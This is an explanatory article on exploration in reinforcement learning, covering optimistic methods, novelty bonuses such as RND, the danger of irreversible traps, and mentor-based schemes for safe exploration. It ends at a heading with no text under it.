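# Built-in Caution and Optimism under Uncertainty in Reinforcement-Learning Exploration

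## What choice does a learning agent face when it meets something new?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts what it does next. Trying unfamiliar options is called exploration. An unfamiliar option may be better than anything the agent has met, or it may do lasting harm, and the agent must decide whether to try it before it can know which.

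Most exploration methods favour approaching new things. They follow optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if unknown options were as good as the evidence allows. Pessimism means acting as if they were as bad as the evidence allows, and many animals start out closer to pessimism. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, call novelty "a double-edged sword for agents and animals alike" and point out that computational work has mostly studied its attractive side.

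### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setting as a loop. At each step, the agent is in a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If the new state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, the problem is a Markov decision process.

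The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards from now on. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.99 it would last about 100 steps on average. When the number of remaining steps is fixed and known, γ can be 1.

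Many tasks come in episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward. A new episode then begins from a fresh starting point. This restart matters for caution because without it an absorbing state is a trap, a state from which the agent can never return to good outcomes.

To choose well, the agent estimates values. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there first. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to learn such estimates, corrects them a little after every step:

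V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracketed term is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′, minus the old estimate, and η sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate. The agent learns Q in the same way, one state and action at a time.

The simplest reinforcement-learning methods keep a separate table entry for every state and action, so the estimate for an action changes only when the agent takes it. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and an untried action would give 2 but has an estimate of 0. A greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest estimate, will settle on the first action and never try the second. The agent has to give up some reward it knows how to get to learn whether another action is better, which is called the exploration–exploitation tradeoff. A crude remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the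 time. A more directed one is an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting states or trying actions the agent knows little about.

Such a bonus is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, whereas an extrinsic reward comes from the task. According to *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022), the main way to use both is to give the agent their weighted sum. The learning rule therefore usually receives a single number that combines novelty and task success. It is much less clear whether that number can also represent danger or whether danger needs a separate signal.

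### Neophobia and neophilia

Animal behaviour researchers call the avoidance of new things neophobia and attraction to them neophilia. A common test of neophobia is to put an unfamiliar object next to familiar food and measure how much the object delays the animal's eating. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, did this with 1,439 birds of 136 species. Migratory species, which often pass through places they barely know, hesitated longer than non-migratory species. This fits the idea that neophobia increases with the danger of an animal's way of life. However, a wary bird may also pass up good food or a nesting site.

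An animal can be both more afraid of new things and more curious about them than others of its species, which makes it harder to treat caution and boldness as two ends of one scale. Tebbich and Teschke (2014), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, caught eight woodpecker finches in a dry coastal zone of the Galápagos, where food is scarce and unpredictable, and ten in a cloud forest, where it is plentiful all year. They expected the coastal birds to be more drawn to novelty and less afraid of it, but the coastal birds turned out to be more fearful as well as more curious. With a loudspeaker beside the feeding dish, the coastal birds delayed their meal by a median of 15 seconds, against 5 for the forest birds. When a toy car appeared with no food nearby, the coastal birds touched it after a median of 84 seconds, while only two of the ten forest birds touched it within half an hour.

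Eighteen birds from two sites provide only limited evidence, and the two tests used different objects and different motives, hunger in one and curiosity in the other. Tebbich and Teschke suspect that predators explain the extra fear, but they had no data on predators. The general idea has wider support, though. In *Seizing opportunities*, Rössler, O'Hara and colleagues (2025) say neophobia and neophilia can work independently, under different selection pressures and perhaps different genes. If that is right, the two are not opposite ends of a single evolved trait, at least in birds.

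### A coin and an unopened box

An agent can be uncertain about a new thing in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a person who knows no Swahili. That person may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but even a perfect model of the coin would give heads a probability of one half before the toss.

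If the agent has to bet once, right now, the difference may not matter, because the probability is one half either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that it starts to matter when the agent can put off the decision or act to gather information.

More data reduces uncertainty only if it is relevant to what the learner is uncertain about. Tossing coins, for example, doesn't reveal what is in the box. Young (2026) proved this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, a learner gathers all its data at one location, where every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to a hidden bit. At a second location, the observation is the hidden bit itself. However much data the learner gathers at the first location, its uncertainty about the second stays at one full bit, while a single observation at the second location removes it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty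 is reducible depends on what data the learner can get. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly holds that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource.

For an exploring agent, that resource is its own behaviour, because it collects its own data. If it stays on familiar ground, it keeps learning about that ground. Straying occasionally helps only in proportion to how often the agent does it. When a small share η of the observations comes from the second place and those observations are noisy, the number of observations the agent needs grows as 1/η.

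### The door

For example, an agent with ten steps left can choose between a safe path, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a door it has never tried. The door gives a reward of 2 per step for all ten steps unless it is a trap, in which case the agent gets 0 forever and cannot come back. The agent assigns the trap a probability q. Because the agent has no experience of this door, q is its hazard prior, its belief before experience about how likely harm is.

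With ten known steps there is no need to discount. The safe path is worth 10. The door is worth 20 with probability 1 − q and nothing with probability q, so its expected return is 20(1 − q). An agent that maximises expected return goes in if

20(1 − q) > 10, that is, if q < 1/2.

The door is worth 14 when q = 0.3, so the agent enters, but only 6 when q = 0.7, so it stays on the path. Waiting does not help, because walking the path reveals nothing about the door. An agent that takes k safe steps and then enters expects k + 2(10 − k)(1 − q), which is linear in k, so the best plan is to enter at once or never. The cutoff does not depend on the number of steps, because with n steps left the agent compares 2n(1 − q) with n, and n cancels.

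The cutoff depends on the size of the reward. If the reward behind the door were m per step instead of 2, for some m above 1, the agent would enter whenever q was below 1 − 1/m. With a reward of 10 per step, it would enter even if the chance of a trap were 85 per cent. Much of the disagreement about built-in caution starts with how people judge this choice. Some readers will find nothing wrong with it, since entering gives the higher reward on average, while others will feel that something is missing from an agent that accepts probable ruin for a large enough reward.

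The uncertainty about the door is epistemic, as with the box. If the agent could look through a keyhole without giving up any reward, it would enter only good doors, and at q = 1/2 its expected return would rise from 10 to 15. If the trap instead worked by a coin toss at the moment of entry, looking would not help. The example has no keyhole, so the agent can learn about the door only by going through it, and by then it is too late to avoid a trap.

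Mistakes in both directions therefore go uncorrected. An agent whose q is too low walks into a trap and gets its evidence when it has no choices left, while one whose q is too high stays on the path and never gets any evidence. Shen and Dayan call this second failure self-censoring. Their modelled mice can be so pessimistic about a new object that they never stay near it long enough to learn that it is harmless.

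### Where caution can sit

A designer might think that an agent with q = 0.3 should stay out, even though the door is worth 14 to it. The designer could make this change in four places.

One source of caution is the agent's beliefs. If the hazard prior q rises to 0.7, the same calculation gives the door a value of 6. The agent still maximises expected return but expects worse outcomes. Another source is the objective, which is what the agent tries to maximise. If q stays at 0.3 but the agent judges each option by the worst half of its possible outcomes, a simple case of the measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the door's value is 8. The two agents make the same choice here, and in Shen and Dayan's study of 26 mice exploring a new object, pessimistic beliefs and risk aversion were indistinguishable in the model. Their effects should diverge with experience, because evidence can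 weaken a pessimistic belief, while risk aversion continues to affect behaviour after the agent has learned all there is to learn.

Caution can also be built into the reward. The designer might subtract 5 whenever the agent enters a state that it predicts to be harmful, which lowers the door's value to 9. A penalty like this, separate from the novelty reward, is a danger term. The agent needs some basis for predicting harm, and if no one has opened the door, that basis cannot be its own experience of the door.

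The rules of the training environment also affect the agent's choice, but they are easy to overlook because they are not part of the agent. If the designer ends the episode every time the agent touches the door, entering earns nothing in training and the agent learns to avoid the door, however safe it is. An observer who saw only the trained agent might conclude that it fears doors.

So an agent can avoid the unknown without having a danger signal. With a well-chosen q, the plain expected-return agent already turns down doors that are probably traps. The argument for something more starts from the fact that an agent can't learn about a trap by falling into it and then doing better. Whatever protects it on the first encounter must be innate, meaning present before the agent's own experience, whether evolution or a designer put it there. That much is hard to dispute, but it is still an open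 question whether danger needs its own innate signal or whether a prior, a cautious objective, a sheltered training environment or a better-shaped reward for novelty can provide the same protection.

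## Why do most exploration methods assume that the unknown is good?

An agent that overrates an untried action will try it, and will either get a good result or correct its estimate. If it underrates the action, it won't try it and so never discovers the mistake. This asymmetry is the main argument for optimism in the face of uncertainty.

The argument for optimism only works if the agent can use what it learns. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) observe that agents benefit from exploring only because they keep meeting similar states. Without such retries, the agent should take whatever action currently looks best. The argument also requires that the agent can undo its mistakes.

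### Optimistic initial values

The simplest way to build in optimism is to start every value estimate too high and then act greedily. Suppose action A always pays 1 and action B always pays 2. Both estimates start at 3.5, and after each try the agent moves the estimate halfway towards the reward it received. It tries A first, and A's estimate falls to 2.25. B now looks better, so the agent tries it three times, and its estimate falls to 2.75, 2.375 and then 2.1875. A's estimate is now slightly higher, so the agent tries A again, and A's estimate falls to 1.625. B's estimate then approaches 2 from above, so the agent never picks A again. If both estimates had started at 0, the agent would have stayed with A after trying it first.

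The starting values have to be higher than anything the actions could return. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses this value for every untried action. But this optimism fades as the agent gains experience, so if A began to yield 5 after the agent had settled on B, the agent would not find out.

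### R-MAX

Researchers long used optimism because it seemed to work. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, justified it formally with an algorithm that takes the idea to its extreme. The R-MAX agent models its environment with a table that lists each action's reward in each state and where the action leads. At first every entry is unknown. The agent assumes that an action with an unknown entry earns the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where the agent keeps receiving Rmax.

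The agent computes the best plan for this model over the next T steps and follows it, recording the rewards and next states it observes. Once it has tried an entry often enough, it marks the entry as known, replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, over any T steps, such an agent either earns close to the best possible average reward or has a real chance of reaching an unknown entry. Suppose first that the known entries are accurate. No plan is then worth less in the model than in reality, so the agent's plan is worth at least as much in the model as the best plan is in reality. The model and reality differ only at unknown entries, so if the agent's average reward falls short of the best by more than α, the shortfall must come from runs that reach one. A run can lose at most Rmax per step on average, so the probability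 of reaching an unknown entry is at least α/Rmax. With Rmax = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the agent has at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching one in those T steps. Since the table is finite, the agent can't keep reaching unknown entries for ever.

In the proof, "often enough" means at least (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ tries of each entry, where N is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 10 states, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion tries. Nobody would run the algorithm with a threshold that high. Strehl and Littman, whose own algorithms have a similar threshold, let the user set it from knowledge of the task. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed an alternative called V-MAX, say that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its early exploration within each state is random.

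Designers can also make the agent less optimistic. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an algorithm that starts with an optimistic model, where the degree of optimism controls how much the agent explores.

### Confidence bounds and count bonuses

In R-MAX an entry is either unknown or known. A confidence bound lets the optimism fade gradually instead. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm has an average reward that the agent does not know. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, presented a rule called UCB1, for upper confidence bound. After trying each arm once, the agent always picks the arm with the highest score:

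score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

t is the total number of plays, and n is the number of plays of this arm. The second term reflects how far the true average could plausibly lie above the observed one. It shrinks as the agent plays the arm and grows slowly while the agent plays others, so the agent eventually plays every arm again.

Strehl and Littman used a similar bonus in full Markov decision processes, where actions also lead to new states. Their agent computes its values from this equation:

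Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

R̂ is the average reward observed so far, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The sum is over the next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each one. The constant β sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus is part of the value equation, it also raises the value of earlier actions that lead towards poorly known states, so the agent can plan many steps ahead to reach them.

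An agent can lose reward this way, as in an example with one state, γ = 0 and β = 1. The agent has taken action A 100 times for an average reward of 0.5, so A's score is 0.5 + 1/√100 = 0.6. It has not tried action B, which always gives a reward of 0.3.

| Tries of B | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
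| 11 | 0.30 | 0.302 | 0.602 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.289 | 0.589 |

The agent takes B twelve times before B's score drops below A's. It then takes A 28 times, until A's bonus has shrunk enough to make B worth a thirteenth try. It will never take B more than 25 times, because at 25 tries the bonus is 0.2, exactly the gap between the two actions. Trying B therefore loses at most 25 × 0.2 = 5 in reward. If B's reward had been 0.8 instead, the agent would have gained 0.3 on every later step. Optimism is attractive because the loss is limited while the gain can continue indefinitely, but the loss is limited only because each bad try loses 0.2 and leaves the agent free to choose again.

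### What the guarantees promise

Auer and colleagues measure success by regret, the expected reward an agent loses because it does not always play the best arm. For two arms whose averages differ by Δ, they proved that UCB1's regret after n plays is at most

8 ln n / Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ.

With Δ = 0.2, the guaranteed limit on the loss is about 369 after 10,000 plays and 553 after a million. An agent that keeps choosing at random a tenth of the time loses at least 0.01 per play on average. This minimum is only 100 after 10,000 plays but 10,000 after a million. The guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the arms' averages do not change.

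Optimism does not always perform best in practice. In Auer and colleagues' experiments, random exploration at a steadily falling rate nearly always did best when well tuned, but its performance dropped quickly when poorly tuned. A tuned variant of UCB1 did about as well in most cases without that sensitivity.

For tasks with many states, Strehl and Littman bound the sample complexity instead, which is the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. With high probability this number is, ignoring logarithms, at most of the order of

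|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the last factor alone contributes a million million. The bound covers the worst case, and later work improved it: *Model-based reinforcement learning* gives a slightly modified R-MAX whose sample complexity grows only linearly with the number of states.

These results assume a finite number of states, which the agent can tell apart, and a known maximum reward. They limit how many bad steps the agent takes, but not when it takes them or how bad each one is. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current state, a mistake it cannot undo stops adding to the count.

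### Novelty without counting

Much of the practical case for bonuses comes from tasks where rewards are rare. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct moves in a row, with two options each time, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example, in which the player moves between rooms full of deadly obstacles and scores only by finding objects or reaching exits.

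Counting visits does not work well in such a game because the agent sees images, and almost no image occurs twice. One solution is the pseudo-count, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016. The agent learns a model that assigns a probability to each image. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it once more and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with N sightings among n images, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

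N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, the pseudo-count is 1. An image the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier ones.

Another solution is to train a neural network to predict what the agent will see next, and to give the agent a bonus when the prediction is wrong. Prediction errors tend to shrink with practice, so a large error suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. But pure noise, such as television static, also produces large errors.

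Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed this source of noise by giving the agent an artificial prediction problem with a fixed answer. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the remaining error:

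i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The method relies on the predictor having had more practice on familiar observations than on new ones; the target's output has no meaning in itself. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was lower when the training images included more examples of that digit.

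They then tested RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards, adding the bonus to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The table gives the final average scores.

| Game | With RND | PPO without bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
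| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. Even without any game reward, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. However, they were poor at longer plans. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors, but the agents usually used them on easier doors that gave an immediate reward.

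### Methods since RND

Newer methods have surpassed these results. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Its method began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tree search guided by uncertainty to find successful routes, then trains a policy on them. These policies averaged 196,312 points, about 24 times RND's 2018 score. This isn't a direct comparison of bonuses, because the new system separates finding a route from learning to follow it.

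RND can also fail on small problems. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on four classic tasks. Its new method, which puts the bonus into the value estimates, learned fastest and finished best on all four. RND learned nothing useful in Mountain Car, and in most runs it missed the best policy in Deepsea, a task where the agent must stay optimistic for a long time to reach the reward. This is plausibly because RND gives its bonus only when the agent arrives somewhere new, so an untried action may not look attractive beforehand, which makes RND less optimistic than R-MAX in this respect.

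RND is still used, however. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to language models learning to solve mathematics problems, using small predictor networks that take the model's internal activations as input, and reports that it works especially well there. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) proposes that RND succeeds because it is a simple form of optimistic value learning, in which the prediction error measures novelty and the agent's value function learns to predict how much novelty lies ahead.

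All these bonuses make the unfamiliar more attractive, but an agent can also explore without one. Nishimori and colleagues score a policy by the best result of several draws instead of the average. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the agent thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B is the rewarding arm. With a single draw, it should always pick B, for an expected reward of 0.75. If only the better of two draws counts, it should pick B with probability 0.75 on each draw, which raises the expected result to 0.8125. This objective favours uncertain options even without a bonus, because a bad draw doesn't lower the score when another one turns out well.

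### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that once a trained agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often interacted repeatedly with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and called it "dancing with skulls".

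Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and so may be rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones. They did not test this, but it fits the way the bonus works. If the agent usually dies before it gets between the laser gates, the predictor is trained on few images from there and its error stays high. In an episode they recorded, the bonus also spiked both when the agent lost a life and when it picked up an object. The bonus measures only how unfamiliar an observation is, so it does not distinguish between the two events. The agent need not be attracted to danger itself, because an equally rare but harmless sight would get the same bonus.

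### The door with a bonus

In the door example, the safe path is worth 10 and the door 20(1 − q), where q is the probability of a trap, so the agent enters when q is below 1/2. Now suppose the designer adds an exploration bonus of 10 for entering. The agent goes in if

20(1 − q) + 10 > 10, that is, if q < 1.

The agent therefore enters unless it is certain that the door is a trap. At q = 0.9, it values the door at 12, although only 2 of that is expected task reward, so it gives up a certain reward of 10 for an expected reward of 2.

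A smaller bonus b moves the cutoff to 1/2 + b/20, so a bonus of 4 would make the agent enter whenever q is below 0.7. A count bonus depends on how often the agent has tried a door, not on how likely the door is to be a trap, so a harmless door and a probable trap get the same bonus on the first visit, even if the designer chooses b with traps in mind.

R-MAX would enter without an added bonus. It would assume that the untried door gives the maximum reward of 2 on all ten steps, so it would value the door at 20. Even if the designer had good reason to think that 99 doors in 100 were traps, the algorithm has no way to represent that information.

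## What happens to a curious agent when mistakes cannot be undone?

Suppose that a bad door costs the agent only one step. It finds nothing inside, steps back out and walks the safe path for the other nine steps, for a total of 9. A good door still gives 20. If q is the probability that the door is bad, the agent should enter if

20(1 − q) + 9q > 10, that is, if q < 10/11.

When a bad door was a trap, the cutoff was 1/2 regardless of how many steps were left. Now it is n/(n + 1) with n steps left, so an agent with more time to use what it finds should accept worse odds. With 100 steps left, it should try the door even if 99 doors in 100 are bad. If bad doors are traps, trying the same door is worth only 2, compared with 100 for taking the path.

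In the reversible version, R-MAX therefore loses at most 1 by always entering, however long it has left. If it enters a trap, it loses n.

### Ergodicity and traps

In work on exploration, an environment is usually called ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that exploration guarantees tend to rely on this property, because it allows an algorithm to just favour states it has rarely visited. After a wrong turn, the agent loses only the time it takes to get back. Most physical systems aren't ergodic, since they would break before exploring much.

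Some researchers use "ergodic" more strictly, for environments where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. They call the weaker property "communicating", as in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025). An environment is communicating if its diameter is finite. The diameter is the expected number of steps on the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to travel between. Regret bounds for such environments often grow with the diameter. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so these bounds no longer limit regret.

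Even the weaker property is more than an agent needs. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), it is enough that every state is escapable, meaning that the agent can get from it to the states that the best policy keeps visiting in the long run. An irreversible move into a better part of the environment therefore does no harm.

Other guarantees deal with traps by restarting the agent from time to time or, like Strehl and Littman's, by judging it only from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that the second approach counts an agent in a trap as a success. They also show why some assumption is unavoidable. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action gives high reward forever and the other gives low reward forever. An agent with no other information has to guess which is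 which, and it cannot undo a wrong guess.

### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that even a much weaker guarantee than low regret is dangerous. Their result covers any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. What happens next may depend on the whole history, and there are no restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies in the same range.

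An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero with probability 1. Even an agent in a trap meets this standard.

The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards for ever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if, for some fixed k and some fixed ε above zero, the agent keeps getting into a recognisable situation where following a particular computable policy for k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε.

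If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or eventually stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

To see why, suppose the agent keeps coming across a lever but only ever pulls it seven times. Some computable environment is identical to the true one except that the eighth pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart without an eighth pull, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes that pull. In the second environment, it could get a value of 1 by pulling the lever each time it comes across it, but its actual value stays below 1 by some margin because of No Heaven. The agent therefore doesn't become optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

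The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. It must also keep trying every other computable policy, for any fixed number of steps, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these policies destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is tried, the chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 37 per cent after 100 tries and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

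One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to rule that out.

"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the proof supports, because destruction also becomes inaccessible if somebody removes the danger. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself. They think an advanced agent in the real world, like a person, could lose every means of self-destruction only by losing much of its other ability. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could put off its dangerous experiments for longer than any designer cares about and still become optimal in the end.

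More importantly for built-in caution, the theorem applies only to agents that must become optimal in every computable environment. An agent that maximises expected return under its own beliefs does not have to meet this requirement and can stay on the safe path permanently. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent of this kind, may stop exploring altogether, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason to reject the optimality requirement than to reject curiosity.

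### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which has the more modest aim of doing at least as well as a mentor. The mentor, such as a human operator, can choose actions on Mentee's behalf. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. It leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor.

The difficulty is deciding when to hand over. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and it calculates how much it expects them to change if the mentor acts for the next m steps. This is the expected information gain. The probability of handing over is

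β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)},

where the sum covers every m from 1 upwards and every k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring, and η sets how readily it explores. Including these earlier values keeps β high for long enough that the mentor has some chance of completing all m steps. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1.

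Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and β falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that Mentee's initial beliefs don't rule out the true environment or the mentor's actual policy. The mentor can be poor at the task as long as it is safe.

They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells held dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap, which gave −30 on every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

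The other agents had no mentor, so the test mainly shows the value of having a mentor that knows where the traps are. But it also shows that a realistic hazard prior isn't enough if the exploration rule can override it. All the agents initially gave each cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, which was slightly too pessimistic, yet those that explored for themselves still walked into traps.

A mentor who knows what is behind the door serves the same purpose as the keyhole. With q = 0.3, asking first raises the agent's expected return from 14 to 17. So the knowledge that protects an agent on a first encounter can come from someone else's experience instead of being innate, but the agent must already have a rule for when to ask.

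Mentee decides when to ask for help based on whether there is something to learn, without accounting for danger. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to close this gap. Their agent also calls a mentor at random, less and less often, but a mentor also takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L for ever, it predicts a value of at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough to bring in the mentor.

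The agent considers every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones. Some of these match the familiar world until a certain event first happens, then give a reward of −L for ever. The possibility of such a hell stops the agent from trying anything new, whereas the possible heaven in the imaginary lever example forces it to try everything. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required.

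This protection applies to good and bad novelty alike. If success requires something no mentor has ever done, the agent may never succeed. The agent is also uncomputable, so any real version would have to approximate it.

### Asking only when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead of Bayesian calculations. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities over T rounds. Regret, the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's, must approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual requirement that average regret per round approach zero.

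One can prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost sure to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds, T, grows. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, but knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. If the agent asks about only a few sections, it has to guess in the rest and will be wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds, these risks leave it with a survival chance of about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

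The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, partly by asking for help at random. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. This works under local generalisation, the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance d adds at most L·d to the risk, where L is now a fixed constant. Mistakes are then rare and small, and both regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

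Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no restarts, where the agent must also earn reward. Regret here is the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it keeps growing if the agent falls into a trap. Over T steps, regret and the number of questions both grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, this expression is about 32,000 with one dimension but 534,000 with ten. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

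### Caution without a mentor

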